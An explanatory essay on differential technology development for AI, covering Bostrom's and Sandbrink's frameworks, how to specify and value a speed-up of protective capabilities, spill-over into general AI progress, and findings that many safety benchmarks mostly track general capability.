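# Deciding which AI capabilities to speed up and which to hold back

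## What differential technology development is

Differential technology development is a strategy for limiting harm from new technologies by trying to influence the order in which they arrive, so that protective technologies come before the dangerous ones they protect against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002), but the practice is much older. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces what may be the earliest case to China's Warring States period, when the school of Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare among cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

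A charitable funder, an AI laboratory or a government can sometimes speed up the development of a particular AI capability, such as forecasting epidemics or finding flaws in software. Applied to AI, the strategy means deciding whether to do so. The people who build and buy the tool can judge their own interest. It is harder to judge whether its earlier arrival would help or harm everyone else, since a tool that helps a hospital repair its computer systems may also help a thief break into them.

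### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2002) defined differential technology development as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that lessen the hazards of other technologies. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) restated both parts as a principle about developing technologies rather than implementing them, and counted natural hazards among the things a beneficial technology can guard against. It also widened the scope from existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential) to include harms that would "merely" devastate civilization. Bostrom was explicit that the aim is relative, so a faster vaccine program serves it even if weapons research continues at the same pace.

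The reasoning starts from the weakness of bans. In 2002 Bostrom argued that nobody could probably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and where the technology needs neither rare materials nor large plants. This weakness matters more when a single violation can do more damage. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can survive some cheating, but one breach of a ban on destructive machines that copy themselves in the natural environment could end humanity. Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

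Bans have a slightly better historical record than that. Sandberg reviewed more than a dozen attempts to restrict a technology, from margarine laws to nuclear non-proliferation, and found that bans can work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, or when few people want it. They tend to fail when small groups can do the work cheaply and out of sight. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, for example, failed largely because code is so easy to copy. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) answers Bostrom with the example of a house lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. That seems right, but it barely weakens Bostrom's argument, since his definition includes delay as half of the strategy.

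Bostrom argued in 2019 that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if people will eventually build everything they can. If protection comes before the danger, the world is prepared, and if it comes after, a shorter gap leaves less time for a disaster. Institutions may also be better able to handle a dangerous invention that arrives later. Sandberg adds that vaccines had no strong reason to come after long sea voyages, and that they would have prevented the massive epidemics in the New World if they had come first.

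In this argument, a defense has to be in use to count as having "arrived". For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defenses deployed before offensive capabilities became available to many independent powers. A vaccine, for example, protects nobody while it sits in a laboratory freezer. He also noted that putting defenses first only gains time, without solving the problem, if protection is much harder to develop than destruction or if destruction keeps the advantage once both technologies are mature.

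Some of his practical advice looks easy to accept, such as avoiding work on bioweapons and improving the monitoring of disease outbreaks. In 2002, Bostrom also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth having early. He wrote that it could advise on policy and would shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defenses against them. Nielsen doubts more generally that technologies sort cleanly into offensive and defensive. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as part of the strategy, and wonders whether this is because public worry has moved from nanotechnology to AI. Whatever the reason, the verdict on superintelligence reversed while the definition stayed nearly the same, so something besides the definition must have influenced it.

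### Four types of technology

Bostrom's definitions leave open how one technology makes another safer. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, distinguish the risk-increasing technology, which is the source of the trouble, from three types that reduce the risk. Sandberg, who is one of the five authors, spells out the differences in his own chapter. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies leave it alone and reduce the danger it poses. Substitute technologies provide the same benefit at less risk. For a coal-fired power station, and for an AI model that finds flaws in software, the types might look like this:

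| Type | Effect on the risk | Coal-fired electricity | AI that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates or raises it | The power station | A model that finds flaws and writes attacks for anyone who asks |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at the station | Safeguards that make the model refuse to write attacks |
| Defensive | Protects against harm from outside the risky technology | Flood barriers | A tool that repairs flaws before attackers reach them |
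| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar panels | A tool that rewrites old programs in a language that rules out common flaws |

Low-emission energy is the paper's leading example because governments and researchers deliberately advanced substitutes for fossil fuels and got results. Solar power was at first too expensive to compete. Early investment was motivated mostly by fear that fossil fuels would run out, and later by concern about pollution and climate change. According to Sandberg, persistent investment lowered prices along a steady experience curve, with each doubling of the total volume shipped cutting the price of a solar module by about 20 percent. At that rate, ten doublings bring the price down to roughly 11 percent of where it started. Low-carbon sources are now rapidly becoming competitive with fossil fuels.

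The claims for differential technology development have become more modest over time. The first version of *Differential technology development*, from October 2022, proposed a "principle" for responsible innovation, a field that tries to steer research toward social benefit while the research is still under way. In announcing it, Sandbrink and colleagues traced the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it dates from 2002. The December 2023 revision described the idea as a "consideration" instead, a lens that helps to generate options to weigh within wider governance. It also included halting risky technologies as well as delaying them. The peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), keeps the same types but renames the approach, though its keywords still include "differential technological development".

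The journal article describes the aim as reducing *specific* risks across a portfolio of technologies. The word "specific" matters because a technology is defensive only against particular risks. Flood barriers, for example, don't protect against soot.

### The terms of the judgment

A solar panel is an easy case because it does one thing and few people dispute that it helps. Sandberg expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, so asking whether AI as a whole is protective isn't very useful. It is more manageable to ask about one capability at a time.

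A *capability* is a kind of task that an AI system can do, such as translating text. The *capability level* is how well, reliably and cheaply a system does that kind of task. A translation app that is good enough for restaurant menus is at a lower level than one that a hospital can trust with dosage instructions and afford to run for every patient. The distinction matters because a capability may help outsiders at one level and harm them at another.

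An *externality* is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those who build, sell or buy a capability. For example, if an AI call filter on one person's phone recognizes a fraudster and reports the number, and the telephone company then blocks that number for everyone, subscribers who never bought the filter benefit. An externality is negative when, for example, someone buys a voice-cloning tool and uses it to defraud a stranger.

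The *offense-defense balance* is how easy attacking is relative to defending, for a given kind of conflict and given actors. In email fraud, for example, AI helps the fraudster write convincing messages and helps the mail provider filter them out. The definition includes the actors because the balance may be quite different for a bank with a security department than for a corner shop with one old laptop. Bostrom treated developments that advance both sides equally as neutral for security, except those made by countries one considers responsible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, notes that systems that identify software vulnerabilities could strengthen both cyberdefense and attacks. It is hard in practice to establish that such a capability is neutral, because one would need to know who gains more from it, and how soon.

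### Why markets build too little protection

A company decides whether to build something by comparing the cost with what customers will pay. It leaves out benefits to outsiders, because outsiders don't pay. In a hypothetical case, an AI system that spots the early signs of an epidemic costs $10 million to build. Hospitals will pay $6 million for it, and people who aren't customers gain $20 million in avoided illness. The system is worth $26 million in all, but a company that built it would lose $4 million.

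Harms produce the opposite error. If a voice-cloning tool also costs $10 million, sells for $15 million and does $12 million of damage to fraud victims, its developer makes a $5 million profit but society as a whole is $7 million worse off. Without intervention, a market can therefore deliver the second tool and not the first, even if no one wants that result.

Environmental economists have studied this problem for decades. Popp and colleagues (2010) observe that the benefits of equipment such as smokestack scrubbers and catalytic converters go mostly to society at large, so market forces alone give little incentive to develop it. Regulation or public research money often provides the initial incentive. The think tank Bruegel (2015) finds the same problem in low-carbon innovation and names three remedies: a price on carbon, support for deploying technologies that can't yet compete, and support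 for research and development. It adds that budgets are too limited to use every instrument on every technology, so someone still has to choose among them.

The shortfall is likely to be worse for the largest risks. Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. Even a national government that pays for it captures only a fraction of the gain. A funder can therefore start by looking at capabilities that mainly benefit people who will never be customers. But customers also refuse to pay for tools that don't work, so a funder can't tell from low demand alone whether a capability is a neglected public benefit or a bad idea.

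### The idea narrowed to AI

In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the strategy "differential AI development" when it is applied only to AI. Forethought divides it into two kinds. "Differential application development" means speeding up beneficial uses of AI, such as tools that help parties negotiate. "Differential paradigm development" means helping safer ways of building AI win out over others.

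AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, illustrate the second idea. Developers can build an agent by placing a language model inside ordinary software that calls on it step by step. People can then read much of what passes between the steps. Alternatively, developers can train the whole agent end to end, rewarding the behavior they want and letting training shape the internal process. Forethought prefers the first design because it is more transparent. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, the more transparent agent is a substitute technology because it does the same job, one hopes with less risk.

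Work on ways of building AI could have lasting effects, because later developers build on the foundations they find. Forethought also lists reasons for doubt. Which design wins may be partly inevitable, and wealthy companies often develop the dominant ones, so competing seriously would be very expensive. Such work might also speed up AI as a whole more than work on a single application does. The line between the two kinds of work is blurry, since one generation's application sometimes becomes the foundation of the next. Most capabilities a funder might single out, including epidemic forecasting, are applications.

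A looser and more political version of the idea came from outside academia. In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position "d/acc", a play on "effective accelerationism", a movement in favor of rapid technological progress. In the passage that CryptoSlate quotes, the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, combines all four in the phrase "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

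The variant "def/acc" emphasizes defense. The careers organization 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin on its podcast and pointed listeners to "def/acc at EF", a program run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. Forethought describes its own project as def/acc specialized to AI, with a focus on existential security, which is narrower than defending society in general. Buterin's version extends well beyond AI. The one-day summit in November 2024 where he gave his talk *The d/acc Vision* also covered longevity, defense against biological threats, and "public epistemics", roughly how a society works out what is true.

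Supporters of d/acc and of Bostrom's principle agree that defense should come first, but they may disagree about which defenses to build. In 2002 Bostrom saw a strong initial case for vigorously pursuing surveillance technology, because it makes rules easier to enforce. Someone who also wants defense to be decentralized and democratic has reason to hesitate. The conflict becomes sharper if powerful AI spreads widely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers a world of light regulation in which rogue actors such as terrorists eventually obtain advanced capabilities. The kind of deterrence nuclear powers practice would not apply to them, so defenders would have to counter each offensive technology directly. The agenda lists surveillance among the technologies that might prevent harm in such a world, and leaves open whether light regulation and faster defense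 would together be enough.

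## Stating what is sped up, by how much, and compared with what

Whether faster defense would be enough depends on which defense arrives faster, and by how much. People arguing about AI often specify neither. A typical example is the question "Is AI for biology good?", which nobody can answer because "AI for biology" covers software that spots outbreaks in hospital records, software that designs vaccines, and a chatbot that coaches a beginner through growing a virus. Someone could reasonably want the outbreak software as soon as possible without ever wanting the chatbot to be built.

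### Turning a topic into a question

Experiments can't settle the broad question either, because each one measures something much narrower. Researchers often measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares biological and other weapons-related studies. In one of them, a computer-based study, AI models made 57 novices about four times as accurate. In an earlier exercise with 15 teams, adding a language model to ordinary web access made no significant difference. Both results can be true because the people, tasks and models were all different. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and model,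 not about AI in general.

The question should specify the users as well as the task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through its users' intentions and actions. That may be too simple for AI systems that act on their own, but it fits the AI that coaches people in growing viruses well enough, because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist could ask it the same questions.

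A question that people can investigate has five parts. For a funder interested in biology, they might look like this:

| Part | Too vague | Specific enough to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | AI for biology | Spotting new respiratory outbreaks in samples of city wastewater |
| Level | Advanced | Catches most outbreaks a week before hospitals do, with few false alarms, at a price a city can afford |
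| Users | Society | Health departments in mid-sized cities |
| Speed-up | Sooner | Six months earlier |
| Comparison | A world without AI | What the same departments would have had on the same date without the funder's money |

The full question is whether people who neither build nor buy this detector would be better off if city health departments had it six months earlier than they otherwise would. This may still be hard to answer, but the funder now knows what to find out. For example, it can ask the departments what they already plan to buy and how many false alarms they would tolerate.

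AI developers already write some of their safety rules in nearly this form. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" biological threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating *known* threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. At the "Critical" threshold, the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. These definitions specify the task, the level, the users and the comparison, but not a number of months, because OpenAI uses the thresholds to decide when a model needs safeguards, not whether to speed anything up. The definitions may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

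### What shrinks a speed-up

The *counterfactual speed-up* is how much earlier a capability arrives with an intervention than without it. If a funder's outbreak detector comes into use in month 18, and a company would otherwise have delivered a similar one in month 20, the speed-up is two months, even though the project took a year and a half.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, gives rough ranges for how much an application can be sped up. If the application is obviously profitable or in fashion, a speed-up of only a few weeks or months may be possible. If it pays badly, few people have imagined it, or some other obstacle holds it back, the speed-up may be many months or even years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine moving an important application forward by decades. These ranges are informed guesses, but it seems right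 that a funder can usually do the least to speed up the capabilities companies most want.

A speed-up can also shrink after the funder has paid for it, and the market is one cause. Companies tend to take the best opportunities early, and where they haven't, a funder's project may displace work they would have done. Forethought warns that the market then returns the application to its earlier path unless the funder keeps supporting it.

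Better general models can also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. A team might spend a year building software around one language model and then find that the next model does the job without it.

Finally, if AI systems take over much of the labor of research, a later team may be able to repeat the whole project for very little money. Suppose a tool costs $5 million to build today and would cost $50,000 in two years. Building it today makes sense only if having it two years earlier is worth the extra $4.95 million.

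Forethought doesn't consider any of these problems fatal. The market may take a year or two to adjust. Funders can choose applications that the market rewards poorly, or work that is slow to automate, such as studies with human participants or experiments limited by the pace of living cells. They can also aim for results in the near future, which is easier to predict.

The size of a speed-up can change over time. In its first year, a detector may be five months ahead of where it would have been without the speed-up, but by its third year it may be only one month ahead. How much the speed-up helps in an outbreak depends on the lead that remains at that time.

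The comparison date is also hard to know, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the funder had done nothing. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a LessWrong post about the same difficulty in the history of science, argues that a discovery probably made little difference if someone else would have made it shortly afterward. A commenter points out that it is hard to verify that nobody else was close, unless the discovery was neglected for a long time, as Mendel's was. A funder can't wait decades for that sort of proof, but it can find out who else is working on the capability, how far they have got, and whether they would carry on without the grant.

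### When a short lead is enough

A lead of a few weeks may still be worth paying for if it comes at the right time. If a detector is ready three weeks early and an epidemic begins in that time, the city benefits even if every competitor has caught up a month later. Forethought adds that when AI is improving quickly, a small difference in time can mean a large difference in capability. A forecasting system that officials ignore might be only a few months behind one they can rely on.

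Short leads matter mainly because they may change the order in which capabilities arrive. Finnveden argues in *Project ideas* that AI's ability to analyze a problem may come either before or after the AI capabilities that cause it. Anyone who puts off hard policy questions until AI can help with them cheaply is betting that it will come before. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* makes a similar case for tools that help people form accurate beliefs. If automated research brings many capabilities within a short period, their order may matter a great deal, and it may be a mistake to wait until the tools are trivially cheap.

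A lead can also matter because it lasts. Early users may produce data that improve the next version, or attract investors who would otherwise have stayed away. How often this happens is uncertain. *Are technologies inevitable*, an essay on whether history would produce the same inventions twice, makes a case that early differences have large and lasting effects, then argues that this view has limits.

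Finnveden has also proposed a test for work that should outlast the current generation of models, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). It has two parts:

- Does the project make use of growing computing power, or does it depend on building in what human experts know? Finnveden is drawing here on the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit more computation tend to win in the long run.
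- Do other people, with more money, already have strong reasons to do the same thing better?

A system that automatically writes forecasting questions and later checks what happened does well on both criteria, because more computing power gives it more questions to train on, and large companies have less reason to build it than to build agents that can work for longer. A forecasting program that follows a fixed series of steps copied from human experts does badly on the first criterion, but Finnveden doesn't expect future forecasting systems to work that way.

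This test doesn't fully agree with the advice in Forethought's later appendices, which favor collecting high-quality data over building software for one model. Such data may be full of human knowledge. A hand-made collection of experts' mistakes would probably stay useful longer than software written for one model, but not as long as a method that generates its own training data. Finnveden notes that work that fails the test can still leave people with useful skills and show companies and governments what AI will soon be able to do.

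### A worked illustration

It is easier to see what a few months are worth with numbers. The dates here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that cheap software for breaking into hospital computers will arrive between month 12 and month 36, with every date equally likely. A tool that repairs the flaws this software exploits will arrive in month 24. There is then a 50 percent chance that the break-in software arrives first. If it does, hospitals are unprotected for zero to twelve months, or six months on average. The expected unprotected time is therefore half of six months, or three months.

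Now a funder brings the tool forward to month 18. The hazard comes first only if it arrives in the first six months of its window, which has a probability of 25 percent. Hospitals then wait three months on average, so the expected unprotected time falls to 0.75 months. The funder has halved the chance that the tool is late but cut the expected unprotected time by three quarters, because the tool is late less often and hospitals wait less when it is.

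The same work might also make the hazard arrive sooner, for example by improving the general models that attackers use. The table shows what happens if this spill-over moves the whole hazard window three or six months earlier.

| Case | Hazard window (months) | Tool arrives | Hazard comes first | Expected unprotected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12 to 36 | Month 24 | 50% | 3 months |
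| Tool six months earlier | 12 to 36 | Month 18 | 25% | 0.75 months |
| Tool six months earlier, hazard three months earlier | 9 to 33 | Month 18 | 37.5% | About 1.7 months |
| Both six months earlier | 6 to 30 | Month 18 | 50% | 3 months |

All four rows can be calculated from *d*, the number of months between the earliest possible date for the hazard and the arrival of the tool. As long as *d* is between 0 and 24, the hazard comes first with probability *d*/24, and the average wait when it does is *d*/2, so the expected unprotected time is *d*²/48. The result depends on the gap and not on either calendar date, so making the tool arrive six months earlier and the hazard three months earlier has the same effect as making the tool arrive three months earlier and leaving the hazard alone. Even a one-month reduction in *d*, from 12 to 11, lowers the chance of being late by about 4 percentage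 points and the expected unprotected time from 3 months to about 2.5.

The last row ties with doing nothing in this calculation, but in reality it could be worse. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if all progress came a year earlier. If humanity ends on a date that progress doesn't affect, such as the date of an asteroid impact, people gain a year at a higher quality of life. But if humanity's own inventions cause the end, it also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year and gain nothing. Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad overall. He treats advancing some kinds of progress relative to others as a different intervention, which could change how long humanity lasts. In the hospital case, making both dates earlier would leave staff unprotected for the same expected time, but with six months less to prepare.

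### What the calculation leaves out

The easiest assumption to drop is that the hazard is equally likely to arrive at any time in the window. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, assumes that danger rises with capability, so that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the stretch it covers. Suppose the probability in the hospital example rises steadily from zero across the window, which also puts three quarters of it in the second half. The hazard then has a 25 percent chance of arriving before a tool that is ready in month 24, and about a 6 percent chance of arriving before one that is ready in month 18. Finishing the tool six months sooner therefore lowers the chance of being late by 19 percentage points instead of 25. A funder who expects the hazard late in the window gains less from this speed-up, because the tool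 was more likely to be on time anyway.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard's date doesn't depend on the tool's, but attackers may hurry to exploit a gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models technologies that help states build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that detect such efforts. If states in the model can exploit lagging detection, the ten-year risk rises by a little over a third in a scenario with "disruptive" AI and more than triples in one with "transformative" AI. Early protection is therefore more valuable than the hospital example implies. A crash program to improve detection cuts the risk by about 64 percent in the disruptive scenario, but only by 37.5 percent in the transformative one. Once the weapons-related technology grows fast enough in the model, measures such as export controls are a better choice than further spending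 on detectors.

"Arrival" has to mean different things for the two technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model which can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone is selling it. A defense arrives only when it is in use, as in Bostrom's argument, so installation time counts. If hospitals need six months to install the repair tool, the version ready in month 18 protects them only from month 24. Without the funder, the version ready in month 24 would have protected them only from month 30. The funder still brings protection forward by six months, but counting installation time raises the expected unprotected period from 0.75 months to 3. Without the funder, it would have been 6.75 months. Attackers may also be delayed, since practical obstacles may prevent them from using a capability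 that already exists.

The example also assumes that hospitals have no protection before the tool arrives and complete protection afterward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing safeguards can be adequate even when AI changes faster than people respond to it. Restrictions already in force may cover the new danger, or developers may hold back a system until better controls are ready. The tool and the hazard may also be the same capability, in which case a single release sets both dates and a funder can't speed up one and ignore the other. For software that finds flaws, *Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* says the important question is whether defenders can use it before harmful uses spread.

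### Common mistakes

A developer's profits from a capability should be counted separately from the public benefit, though people who are excited about the capability often combine them. Suppose a new fraud filter would earn its developer $60 million a year and save people who never buy it $1 million a month. If a grant brings the filter forward by two months, those people save $2 million, whatever the developer earns. Some of the developer's earnings in those two months would otherwise have gone to its rivals. The profit also suggests that another company would soon have built a similar filter, so the grant may bring it forward by less than two months.

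Another mistake is to compare the capability with no AI at all, which misleads someone deciding what to speed up. Suppose health departments take 21 days to detect an outbreak without AI, 10 days with the AI tools they can already buy, and 8 days with a proposed new tool. The new tool would be 13 days faster than no AI but only 2 days faster than the existing tools, and that advantage would last only until someone else built an equally fast tool. Comparing with no AI is the right approach for measuring AI's total contribution. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this by starting from the risk without language models and then estimating how much those models add.

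Comparing each system with what is already public causes a different problem, because the baseline rises as public AI tools improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes thresholds that count only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Under such thresholds, ten successive models could together add a great deal of uplift without any one of them crossing the threshold. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this. The word "uplift" is also ambiguous about the comparison. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI help, and OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model to the next. A speed-up should be compared with what the same users would have had on the same date without the intervention.

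Ignoring who gets the tool first is also a mistake. In the hospital example, suppose that the repair tool reaches large hospitals in month 18 and small clinics in month 30, and that the two groups are equally large. The average date is still month 24. Large hospitals can expect 0.75 unprotected months and clinics 6.75, for an average of 3.75. That is worse than if everyone had received the tool in month 24, because the delay adds more unprotected months at the clinics than the early start removes at the hospitals.

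The first user is often the developer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competition between AI firms, including the lag between what a firm can do internally and what it has released. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. Access matters for advice as well as for weapons and repairs. Finnveden thinks that if AI becomes powerful enough at forecasting and analysis, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so they can check one another. A grant that gave one of them such a system a year early could leave everyone else worse off, even if the system's advice was excellent.

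## Estimating the spill-over into general AI progress

Even if everyone gets a helpful tool at the same time, the work behind it may speed up progress in general or dangerous capabilities. The progress it causes in those capabilities is called *spill-over*. For example, a team building an outbreak detector might find a cheaper way to train models on long, messy records. If a large AI company then uses that method to train its next general model, the model arrives sooner for both hackers and health departments.

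### How helpful work speeds up other AI

Spill-over happens most directly through shared techniques, as in the detector's case. Forethought points out that automating research in one field may also help to automate it in another. For example, a system that runs biology experiments has to plan, write code and work out why something failed, and AI researchers spend much of their time on the same things. A successful project can also create hype, which brings more investment into AI generally. But it may slow general progress by hiring talented people who would otherwise have improved general models.

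Some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, are so far from the core of AI development that Forethought expects them to affect general AI progress only through hype and hiring. These two effects work against each other, and the net effect is likely to be very small. Whether to speed up such a tool then depends almost entirely on what the tool itself does.

Each route's effect can be expressed in days of general AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so developers need a third as much computing power as a year earlier to reach the same capability. At that pace, a technique that raises efficiency by 1 percent adds ln(1.01)/ln(3) of a year of progress, or about three days. The other inputs in the table are invented for illustration. The calculation assumes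 that there are 10,000 general AI researchers and that progress is proportional to their number.

| Route | Assumption | Effect on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | The project hires 10 of the researchers for a year | 9 hours later |
| Hype | Publicity leads companies to add 10 researchers for a year | 9 hours earlier |
| Shared technique | General models become 1% more efficient to train | 3 days earlier |
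| Shared technique | General models become 10% more efficient to train | 32 days earlier |

The last two rows also assume that nobody else would soon have found the technique. Even so, a funder worried about spill-over should probably pay more attention to what a project publishes about training than to who it hires. Speeding up general AI progress by three days hardly matters compared with a protective tool's six-month head start, but speeding it up by a month does.

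Forethought counts an earlier arrival of advanced AI as a downside of a project, but doesn't think it rules the project out. This means comparing the benefit of having the application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. People disagree about how much an extra month of preparation is worth, but whatever value they put on it, some applications will be worth the lost time. Forethought expects the loss from going without them to grow as AI applications come to drive more of what matters in the world.

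### Improving safety relative to capability

Research meant to make AI safer can also make models more generally capable, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call a *capabilities externality* in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning about typical problems. They don't claim that these capabilities are bad. A smarter model avoids some mistakes but can do more damage if someone misuses it, so the overall effect on safety is mixed.

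Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the detection score by building a more accurate classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't count that improvement as differential progress, because ordinary AI research would have produced it anyway.

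Suppose that, across existing classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point on the detection test. A method that adds two points of accuracy and one point of detection has only moved along the existing trend. A method that adds one point of detection and no accuracy has made the classifier safer relative to its capability. (These numbers are invented.)

Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure a method's effect on the safety goal and its effect on general capability, for example on a standard image-recognition test. At a minimum, the method should improve the balance between the two. More cautious researchers should also aim to leave general capability roughly unchanged.

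Researchers can sometimes split a goal and pursue only the safer part. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. A calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on calibration and honesty instead.

Some researchers argue that they need more capable AI to study certain long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require it, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. The second point partly undermines their own position, because a safety team does less harm by making an advance first if others will soon make it too.

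Another objection is that a well-meaning laboratory has to race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and think the laboratory might reduce risk more by spending the money it would use for racing on safety. They are more worried that safety work could create false confidence and lead companies to release models too early, though in 2022 many companies didn't have a safety team.

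A better balance doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose a new safeguard makes a model 20 percent less likely to give a dangerous answer, and this reassures enough customers to double the model's use. The number of dangerous answers would rise by 60 percent, even though the safeguard left general capability unchanged and would pass even the stricter test. The test can detect spill-over through shared techniques, but not through hype, investment or wider use, because benchmark scores don't measure these.

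### Correlating safety benchmarks with general capability

Two years later, Hendrycks and a larger group published *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It examined the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to measure safety, to find out how many mostly measure general capability. If a benchmark does, a company can train a bigger model, get a higher score and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

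They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its value on this combination. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

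For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and minus 100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low.

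| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that fit human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Wins users' votes against other models | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
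| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, and that verbal arguments were an unreliable way to predict which ones. For example, ETHICS and Sycophancy both belong to "machine ethics", but more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on Sycophancy. These results come from models available when Llama-3 70B was among the most capable.

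The strongly negative results need a different reading. For someone estimating spill-over, the weapons benchmark's −87.5 percent may be the most worrying number in the table, because it suggests that models gained weapons-related knowledge as they became more capable in general. Ren and colleagues don't consider this benchmark prone to safetywashing, since nobody can improve the score by making a model more capable. They are right that developers can't use it to advertise general progress as safety progress.

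### What newer studies found

A much larger comparison supports part of this picture. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of them. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety topic. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or refuses too many harmless ones, were exceptions. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

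Desai and colleagues also found that whether two benchmarks used an AI model to grade free-form answers predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they tested the same thing. Some of the correlation that this method measures between safety and capability benchmarks may therefore come from how researchers score them.

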